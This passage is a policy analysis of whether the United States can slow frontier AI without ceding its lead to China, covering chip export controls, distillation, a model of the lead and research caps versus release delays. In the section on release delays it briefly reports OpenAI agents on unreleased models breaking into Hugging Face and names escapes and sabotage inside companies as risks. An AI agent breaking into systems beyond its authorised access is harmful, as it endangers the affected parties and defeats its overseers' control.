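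The controls take effect at different speeds. A ban on renting chips to Chinese developers can take compute away from them within months, because the rented chips are outside China. A ban on sales only slows the growth of their compute. Smuggled chips already in China will keep working for years, whatever rules the United States adopts. A president who wanted quick protection during a six-month slowdown would get most of it from the rental ban, while limits on lithography machines would affect what China can make several years later.

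Denying chips to China costs American sellers little at present. The bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule might cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). But Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for the same chips. A long American slowdown could change that. If American developers stopped ordering chips for larger training runs, Nvidia would have chips to spare and more reason to press for sales to China. A government that relied on denying chips to China would then have to resist pressure that its own policy had increased.

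### Trading access for a mutual slowdown

The other approach treats chip access as something to trade. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten to throttle China to get a deal that binds both sides.

Such a threat gives China a reason to slow only if Beijing expects the United States to lift it in return. American policy has not treated the controls this way. Jake Sullivan, who oversaw them as Joe Biden's national security adviser, told The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that they "should not be up for negotiation". The Trump administration has negotiated over them, but in trade talks. The Carnegie Endowment noted that Trump seemed to have received nothing from China in return for allowing H200 sales. Neither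 approach has led China to accept any restraint in AI.

The threat also has to be worse for China than slowing down. On Rhodium's 2027 figures, Beijing would have to choose between slowing down and racing with half the compute it would otherwise have. If Chinese factories could make up the difference by 2030, the threat would amount to about three years' delay, and it would weaken every year as the factories grew. A leader that plans to bargain with chips should do so while the supply chokepoints still restrict China.

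China has refused most of the H200s on offer, which suggests that finished chips are not much of a reward. Tech Trenches reports that Beijing wants looser controls and has asked for relief on high-bandwidth memory, which would help Huawei make more of its own chips. But supplying memory or lithography machines would weaken the leverage that made the deal possible, and China could keep them if it later broke its promise.

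Rented compute would be a safer reward because the owner can withdraw it. In one of Rhodium's scenarios, Chinese firms rent American chips through large American cloud companies. If Washington offered this in exchange for limits on training, it could end the service after a violation, and the cloud company could check how its customers used the chips. But Chinese leaders have spent years trying to escape dependence on American chips and may not want a reward that increases it.

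### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs on terms that would have kept it ahead in the meantime. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the Truman administration at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with uranium mines. The authority would inspect all countries, and no government could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system was working.

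Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and discuss enforcement afterwards. Baruch's order would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own bomb programme while the United States still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check Soviet laboratories. On 1 July, with the talks under way, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Security Council never adopted it.

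A fairer offer might have failed too, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and may not have given it up on any terms. But the plan gave him an easy reason to refuse.

A pacing deal could give China the same kind of reason through a rule that seems neutral. Suppose the United States has 900 units of compute and China has 100, and both agree to spend at most 15% on research into stronger models, the cap that Larsen and Dean suggest for American companies. The United States could then use 135 units and China 15, so the ratio would stay at 9 to 1 while both complied. If each side could instead use at most 30 units, they would be equal, but the United States would give up almost all of its research advantage. A cap that started near the 15% rule and moved towards equal limits over several years would give China a reason to join and the United States time to see whether China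 complied. American politicians who want the largest possible lead would probably reject it.

Cold War missile talks support Salib's view that a follower will not accept permanent inferiority. In 1964 the Soviet Union rejected a missile freeze that would have preserved a large American lead, though the two sides also disagreed over inspections. By 1972, when the two countries agreed on limits, the Soviet Union had built more land-based long-range missiles than the United States, and the agreement let it keep the larger number.

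Anthropic argues the opposite, that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. Leverage does require some advantage, but the United States has had a large one in chips since 2022 and has neither asked for nor obtained a Chinese limit on AI development. An advantage can bring China to negotiate only if American officials are willing to give up some of it in the talks.

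### Do controls speed up Chinese chip-making?

Jensen Huang argued for years that barring American chips would push China to build its own industry, while selling them would keep China dependent. Controls do give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei even when its chips are worse. But the Carnegie Endowment points out that China's effort to build its own supply chain began long before the United States restricted AI chips. According to CNAS, China has raised close to $100 billion for chip-making through its state investment fund. In 2026, Beijing turned away most of the H200s available to it, which is further evidence against Huang's argument.

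The strongest form of the objection can be tested with Rhodium's forecasts for 2030, which give the ratio between compute in the United States and all compute available to Chinese firms.

| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms rent through American clouds | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement of controls | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

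If American policy has no effect on Chinese factories, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead in either column. If enforcement instead causes Chinese production to grow quickly when it would otherwise have grown slowly, the ratio is 5 to 1 with or without enforcement. Even then, the controls would do no harm by 2030 and would have widened the gap in 2027. They could do harm after 2030, because China would have a stronger chip industry and the United States would have lost a source of leverage. These forecasts come from one firm, Rhodium, which thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled course between the two policies.

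The objection is therefore weak for a country that wants to slow AI for a year or two, but stronger for one that hopes to hold China back for a decade.

### China's chokepoints

China has chokepoints of its own. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that go into magnets for missiles, drones, cars and chip-making machines. When the trade war escalated in 2025, Beijing restricted exports of them, and factories in the United States and Europe ran short. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who warns that Washington has to be careful because of this, and adds that American data centres need many Chinese components.

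The United States and China have already traded relief from one set of export restrictions for relief from another. In September 2025 the United States extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms, which would have covered thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. China responded in October with much wider controls on rare earths. After Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of that month, both sides suspended their new rules for a year. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) set the American suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless the agency extended it.

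This exchange shows that the two governments can swap restrictions and keep to the bargain, which is somewhat encouraging for a throttling deal. But it also limits what the United States can demand. If American officials threatened to cut off all of China's rented compute unless it slowed its AI developers, China could threaten to stop selling magnets until the United States withdrew the threat. Uranium suppliers faced no comparable threat from Pakistan or India.

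### How slowing looks from Beijing

Controls could also spoil the cooperation that a slowdown needs. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November rule. The commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures. Yet Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after the rule appeared and got on well. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* suggests this was because the administration wrote a rule strict enough to calm critics at home without antagonising Beijing too much. Rules as strict as those assumed in the strict-enforcement case of Rhodium's forecast would be a harder test of relations.

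Suspicion of American motives may be the more lasting problem. Chinese state media already describe the chip controls as containment. Tech Trenches quotes a Global Times commentary from the summer of 2026 that called them a failed attempt to hold China back by starving it of resources. American calls to pace AI development can be read the same way. In his September essay, Amodei asked democracies to slow down but also to keep their lead as large as possible, partly by refusing China advanced chips. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Americans would manage the slowdown while China bore the chip shortage.

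Chinese suspicion of containment is easier to answer if the United States slows first and visibly, without new chip controls. A cap on American research would be hard to describe as containment of China. The United States would keep the controls already in force, but it would go through the slowdown without the protection that new ones could give.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

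American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed until September 2026, when Trump and Xi revived them and agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads for the United States, met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng to create a dialogue in which each country can notify the other of AI threats, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun.

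The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed a human must always be involved in launching a major military operation, and that AI must not act by itself. He added, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, that this would not affect competition between the two countries. The agreement he described goes further than the promise on nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appears in no written statement from the talks. According to the Global Times, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

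None of the agreements announced so far limits how fast the United States or China develops AI. Before the September meeting, American officials wanted to discuss cyberattacks, sharing information about threats, and distillation, while Chinese officials wanted looser export controls. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology. A government that won't limit its own developers can offer only chips in exchange for Chinese limits.

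An incident-reporting channel could still help a country that slowed frontier AI alone. If an American developer stopped a training run after an accident, officials could use the channel to tell Beijing why, making the pause harder to mistake for a trick or a failure. The trade truce between the two countries runs until 10 January 2027. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says the leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, with the dispute over chips unresolved.

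## What happens to the leader's lead when it slows down

Donald Trump and others who oppose slowing American AI expect China to keep its present speed and overtake the United States. "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Trump wrote on 21 September, according to Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026). Their opponents reply that Chinese developers get part of their speed from American ones and would slow down too. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment compares the United States to a speedboat and China to the water skier it pulls.

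No state that renounced a weapon had a rival that depended on its research in this way. Soviet laboratories did not rely on American germ weapons research, so they lost little when Nixon ended it. The first Soviet atomic bomb did copy an American design, but the United States never stopped building bombs, so nobody knows how the Soviet programme would have fared without a leader to follow.

Chinese AI developers gain speed by drafting behind the leader, through distillation, published methods, training data that gets cheaper with time, and theft. How much a slowdown would shrink the United States' lead depends largely on how much of China's progress comes from drafting.

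### A simple model of the lead

This illustrative model measures progress in months of work at the leader's normal speed. At the start, both sides advance at that speed, and the leader is *L* months ahead. A share *s* of the rival's progress comes from the leader. If the leader slows to a fraction *u* of its normal speed, that part of the rival's progress slows in proportion, while the rest continues as before.

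- Rival's speed: **1 − s + su**
- Lead after *t* months: **L − t(1 − u)(1 − s)**

The table starts from a lead of seven months, the average gap that Epoch AI has measured.

| Share of rival's progress that comes from the leader | Lead after a year at half speed | Lead after a year's full stop | Time at half speed until the lead is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 month | 5 months behind | 14 months |
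| 0.25 | 2.5 months | 2 months behind | 19 months |
| 0.5 | 4 months | 1 month | 28 months |
| 0.75 | 5.5 months | 4 months | 56 months |
| 1 | 7 months | 7 months | Never |

Trump's position assumes that the share is close to 0, and Sheehan's comparison assumes that it is close to 1. Each conclusion follows almost automatically from its assumption.

The model slightly overstates the leader's remaining lead because it assumes the rival slows down at once. In practice, a Chinese developer would keep learning for some months from models that American companies had already released. If the rival's slowdown began four months after the leader's, a year at half speed with a share of 0.5 would leave the leader three months ahead instead of four.

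### How much of China's progress comes from the United States

The most detailed estimate is from the Institute for Progress (IFP), as reported by ChinaTalk. By that estimate, a 16-fold advantage in compute should put the leading American developers about 13 months ahead, but distillation cuts that lead by 6.5 months.

The institute's August 2026 report uses somewhat different figures, attributing the present lead of about eight months to a tenfold compute advantage and citing an American industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven more. On either set of figures, copying removes roughly half of the lead American developers would otherwise have. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. These estimates may well rest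 on the same thin evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

A 16-fold compute advantage is four doublings, so a 13-month gap works out to about 3.25 months per doubling. Closing half the gap through distillation is therefore worth two doublings, equivalent to giving Chinese developers four times as much compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reached a similar answer by comparing models trained on a stronger model's outputs with ordinary ones. It guessed that the method saves several-fold in compute, but less than the tenfold that Chinese developers lack.

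Epoch AI calls this evidence patchy, and the results vary with the size of the copy. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems, while a copy with 32 billion active parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. A developer without the chips to run a large model therefore gains less from copying one.

The institute's figure of 6.5 months is a distance, while *s* in the model is a share of speed, and there are two ways to convert one to the other. If drafting always closes half the distance between the leader and what the rival could do alone, *s* is exactly 0.5. Alternatively, drafting might give the rival a fixed bonus of 6.5 months, which it would keep until it caught up and had nothing left to copy. The table shows how the lead would shrink if American developers stopped completely.

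| Months since the leader stopped | Lead if drafting closes half the distance | Lead if drafting gives a fixed bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 6.5 | 3.25 months | None |
| 13 | None | None |
| After 13 | The rival pulls ahead | The rival pulls ahead |

China could draw level after 6.5 or 13 months, depending on the assumption. Copying helps a follower catch up but not pull ahead, so on both assumptions China could take the lead only after 13 months, when its own work had covered the whole distance. If the leader ran at half speed, China would overtake it after 26 months.

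Some people in Chinese AI have made the same point. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. He said that copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap, according to the Chinese outlet LatePost, cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. The Information reported another reason for the ban, to avoid angering the White House.

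The steady lag of Chinese models is limited evidence of what would happen if American developers slowed down. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a delay of a few months that holds year after year fits a regular cycle of copying. Epoch AI thinks the lag has stayed about the same because the compute gap has too. If Epoch is right, Chinese developers might keep much of their speed if American ones slowed. Both explanations fit the same measurements, and only an interruption in copying or a change in compute could distinguish between them.

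### The interruption of November 2026

Something close to that test has begun. American companies made distillation harder in the autumn, and the rule on renting chips abroad took effect on 19 November. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

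Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The company has also started distilling from Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to copy.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that safeguards against distillation slow updates to existing models, because Chinese developers use copied outputs in the later stages of training. He said limits on rented chips slow pretraining, the large first stage that a new flagship needs.

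These reports support the view that China's speed depends on the United States, but they come from unnamed people, and the two measures came too close together to separate their effects. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the quality of Kimi K3. Z.AI still released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, a smaller model that it says performs like models three or four times its size. In all these cases American companies cut off access, whereas a slowdown would be a gentler change that left Chinese developers with access but fewer new abilities to copy.

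Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the US lead over China could widen to about nine months, from between three and six. That would give the United States more room to slow down, provided the safeguards against copying hold, but Anthropic expects copiers to find ways around them.

### Limits on research

ChinaTalk combined the available estimates to assess what would happen if the United States slowed down alone. Its first scenario limits what companies put into research, for example by capping compute or the use of AI in AI research. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would then lose a good part of its lead, but probably not all of it.

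Each step up in ability takes several times more compute than the last, so a developer that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than one might expect. At 3.25 months per doubling, halving research compute sets a developer back about three months. Larsen and Dean's cap would cut research on stronger models from 64% of a company's compute to 15%, which is just over two halvings, or nearly seven months of progress. If drafting behind the leader lets followers close half of any gap, the measured lead would shrink by only half that amount, from 6.5 months to about three.

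This calculation treats compute as the only factor and assumes that Chinese developers do not change their behavior. The value of a doubling is also uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, or 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling. At the upper figure, Larsen and Dean's cap would shorten the lead by 15 months before any allowance for drafting.

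The essay is about much lighter rules, such as publishing a safety policy, testing for dangerous abilities and reporting the results. It estimates that these add 1 or 2% to the cost of training. On the institute's figures, losing 2% of compute sets a developer back about three days. Objections about China are very weak against rules this light, and arguments about the race should be kept for rules that really limit research.

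Parrack measures the lead by research speed instead of months. A leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, but he estimates that its research is only about 1.9 times as fast because many experiments have to wait for the results of others. The American developer could match its counterpart's speed with 29% of its own compute. With 57%, twice as much as the Chinese company has, it would still do research about 1.4 times as fast and have 43% left for safety and security.

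His estimate also gives a rough check on the model. If a Chinese developer working alone would move at 1/1.9, or 53%, of an American rival's speed, the gap should grow by more than five months a year. It has stayed near seven months since 2023, so the other 47% must come from somewhere. If drafting supplies all of it, the share *s* is a little under one half, close to the value derived from the institute's figures. But some of it could come from Chinese ingenuity, and the compute ratio may have been smaller in earlier years.

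Parrack also argues that the United States, with about nine times China's AI compute, could run about nine times as many AI workers if the models were equally good. If China put half of its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left to run AI workers (8.5 units to China's 0.5). Lennart Heim made a similar argument earlier in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He wrote that export controls limit a country's total computing more than any one training run, so China can produce a competitive model and still have far fewer chips to run it on.

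Running more AI programs than a rival helps most when the models are close in quality. Nine mediocre programs might all miss a software flaw that one better program finds, so a large AI workforce offers little protection if the rival's models become much better. More chips also don't help an army or a factory that has not adopted AI. Astral Codex Ten expects China to compete mainly on adoption, by putting slightly weaker AI into drones, robots and factories sooner. A cap on research would not hinder American firms from doing the same, and would free compute for it.

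One of AI Futures Project's arguments for limiting American companies is that Chinese developers would have weaker models to distil and fewer good methods to steal. The group's own nine-month rule could reduce this benefit, because companies could sell a model before they were allowed to use it in AI research. Chinese developers who reach American models through resellers could then use the newest one in their research months before the company that made it.

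### Delays in release

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, companies can build models at full speed but must hold each one longer before release for safety tests. This delays the release of new abilities without slowing development inside the companies. Chinese developers can distil only models they can access, so the delay leaves them with older models to copy.

The institute's figures allow a comparison between a year at half speed and an extra six months before every release. After a year of either, the best American model on sale would be only six months of progress better than at the start, so Chinese developers would have the same models to copy in both cases. In each pair of figures below, the higher assumes that drafting closes half the distance, and the lower assumes that it gives a fixed bonus.

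| After one year | Research at half speed | Six more months before each release |
|---|---|---|
| Progress inside American companies | 6 months | 12 months |
| True lead over China | 3.5 or 0.5 months | 9.5 or 6.5 months |
| Lead that customers can see | 3.5 or 0.5 months | 3.5 or 0.5 months |
| Main risks left in place | Misuse of models already on sale; a smaller lead | Escapes and sabotage inside the company; theft of unreleased models |

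The leader's true lead starts at 6.5 months, so delaying release preserves or widens it, as ChinaTalk also concludes. But limiting research shrinks the lead.

Release delays look much better for a government that worries mainly about China, but they do little to reduce the dangers inside the company. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on unreleased models, so holding those models back from customers would not have prevented the break-in. A longer delay would also give a company more time to use a model to build its successor before outsiders had examined it. The Institute for Progress also warns that a company could gain economic or political power from abilities that nobody else has.

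Delaying releases also keeps stronger models from people who could use them to find and fix software flaws, unless companies give vetted defenders early access. A delay loses a company as much business as slower research would, because customers see the same smaller lead. According to ChinaTalk, much of the revenue American companies lost would not go to Chinese ones, but some would.

A government could combine the two measures, as ChinaTalk suggests, so that the lead preserved by delaying releases offsets the lead lost by limiting research. With a starting lead of 6.5 months, a year of research at half speed and a further six-month release delay would leave a true lead of 6.5 months if drafting closes half the distance. The best model on sale would then be no better than it was a year earlier, and companies would find that rule hard to accept.

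### Chinese innovation

The analysis above assumes that the share of Chinese progress that comes from the United States stays fixed. Chan told a House committee in April that distillation does not fully explain the rise of Chinese developers, whose published research American scientists recognise as original. DeepSeek, for example, devised methods that cut the memory a model needs to run.

Epoch AI doubts that new methods can make up for a large compute gap. A company with more chips can adopt its rivals' innovations, often gains more from them, and can run more experiments. Epoch AI thinks the companies with the most compute made most of the important discoveries, including the transformer and reasoning models.

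A long American slowdown could make Chinese companies less dependent on copying, though. AI Under Heaven reports that they copy partly because it is the quickest way to keep up. With less to copy, some of them would put more people and chips into original work, and less of their progress would depend on the United States. Hindustan Times raises the same worry about cutting off distillation. A slowdown of a few months would hardly give Chinese companies time to reorganise, but one of several years might.

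### AI that speeds up AI research

A leader that slows could be in more danger if the rival's models become good enough to speed up the rival's research. Suppose the leader runs at half speed and the share *s* is 0.5. The rival then moves at 0.75 of normal speed, and a seven-month lead lasts 28 months. If AI doubled the speed of the rival's own half of the work, the rival would move at 1.25 times normal speed and the lead would last only about nine months.

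The same development could widen the lead of a country that did not slow. Epoch AI points out that companies with more compute can run more copies of the best models as researchers. In April it thought this effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. A leader that slowed during those years would give up the gain its chip advantage was about to bring.

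Evidence that AI progress has begun to accelerate is mixed. The Institute for Progress notes that Anthropic's own tests showed its Mythos models starting a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no acceleration up to August. METR's simple forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Until a clear acceleration appears, the simple model is a fair guide to a slowdown of about a year. If one appears, estimates of how long the lead will last must be redone within months, and a government that has slowed its developers needs to know quickly what Chinese developers are doing.

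### Models that stay inside American companies

The measured lead of seven months compares models on sale. ChinaTalk adds two months for finished models that American companies hold back, which would make the lead nine months. Both columns of leads in the first table would then rise by two months. If China did not depend on the United States at all, a year at half speed would still leave a three-month lead, and the lead would last 18 months at that speed instead of 14.

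Those two months are worth having only if nobody steals the models. The Institute for Progress says AI companies cannot currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing their model weights. A successful theft would wipe out most of the lead in a day, whether or not the leader had been racing.

### Time that nobody uses

Parrack argues that slowing would protect the lead by giving companies time to improve their security. Whether that makes up for the shorter lead depends on how much it reduces the risk of theft. Suppose a theft would erase the lead. With a 50% chance of theft, a seven-month lead averages 3.5 months. A slowdown that cut the lead to four months and the chance of theft to 10% would leave an average of 3.6 months. The two averages are about equal only because the risk was very high and the slowdown removed most of it.

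If the company did nothing with the extra time, the chance would stay at 50% and the average would fall to two months, so a slowdown without security work is the worst outcome on this calculation. Safety research and repairs to vulnerable software also benefit only if the extra time is spent on them. A country that waits without making those repairs still faces the same attacks. The Institute for Progress expected Chinese organisations to have models as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which it said left about four months to strengthen American computer systems.

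Parrack also argues that racing itself wastes time. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to accidents, forced pauses and a cancelled release, so a steadier pace might have slowed it little overall. That seems right for a short delay, but it does not show that a leader could work at half speed for a year without losing any of its lead.

### The case against slowing

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, gave the official position that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, "so really, every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*). Amodei, who wants to slow down, partly agrees. He wrote in September that if democracies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

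The best argument for this view is that nobody knows the share *s* to within a factor of two, and a mistake would be serious. The argument holds even if China would lose some of its speed. A government that slowed to half speed believing that the share was 0.75 would expect to be 5.5 months ahead after a year. If the share were 0.25, the lead would be 2.5 months, and the government might not find out until new Chinese models appeared. If AI began to speed up its own development in the meantime, the remaining lead could disappear before the government reacted. A country that keeps racing avoids this mistake but accepts the risks of its own technology.

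That is a good reason to slow in small steps, measure the gap often and keep the means to speed up again. It is a weaker reason never to slow, because it would apply just as well to a lead of two years. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and none had a clear answer. She thinks the worry is partly psychological and would persist whatever the measurements showed.

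Qian also examines three advantages that people expect to carry China past the United States during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to use it on. It has many researchers, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. It has a lot of data, but most improvement now comes from specialised training data, which Chinese companies still buy. None of these would change the balance during a slowdown of a year or two, though electricity could matter later if China solved its chip shortage.

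Officials who count every month of lead lost to a slowdown should also count the months lost to other policies. Astral Codex Ten cites a calculation that unrestricted sales of advanced chips would cut the American advantage in new compute from at least tenfold to about twofold. At 3.25 months per doubling, a lasting drop from ten to two would lose the US around 7.5 months of progress, more than Larsen and Dean's cap. According to the essay, Sacks worked to loosen chip controls while opposing safety rules because, he argued, they would help China.

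### One firm slowing alone

A firm cannot use most of these arguments. Its nearest rivals are American firms that are only a few months behind and have their own chips, so they depend on it much less than a Chinese start-up does. If a firm with a three-month lead dropped to half speed and its rivals drew 20% of their progress from that firm, the lead would be gone in seven and a half months. If the firm stopped completely, the lead would last less than four months.

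If one American firm slowed down, China would not slow much. Chinese developers copy whichever American models are best and easiest to copy. Moonshot, for example, turned to Google and Meta. If Anthropic slowed and OpenAI did not, the best American model would improve almost as fast as before, and so would the Chinese models copied from it. The national lead would hardly change, which weakens the charge that a cautious firm lets China win the race. But the firm itself would fall behind the frontier.

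A national limit would slow Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together, so none would lose its place to the others. Chinese developers would also have fewer new abilities to copy from them.
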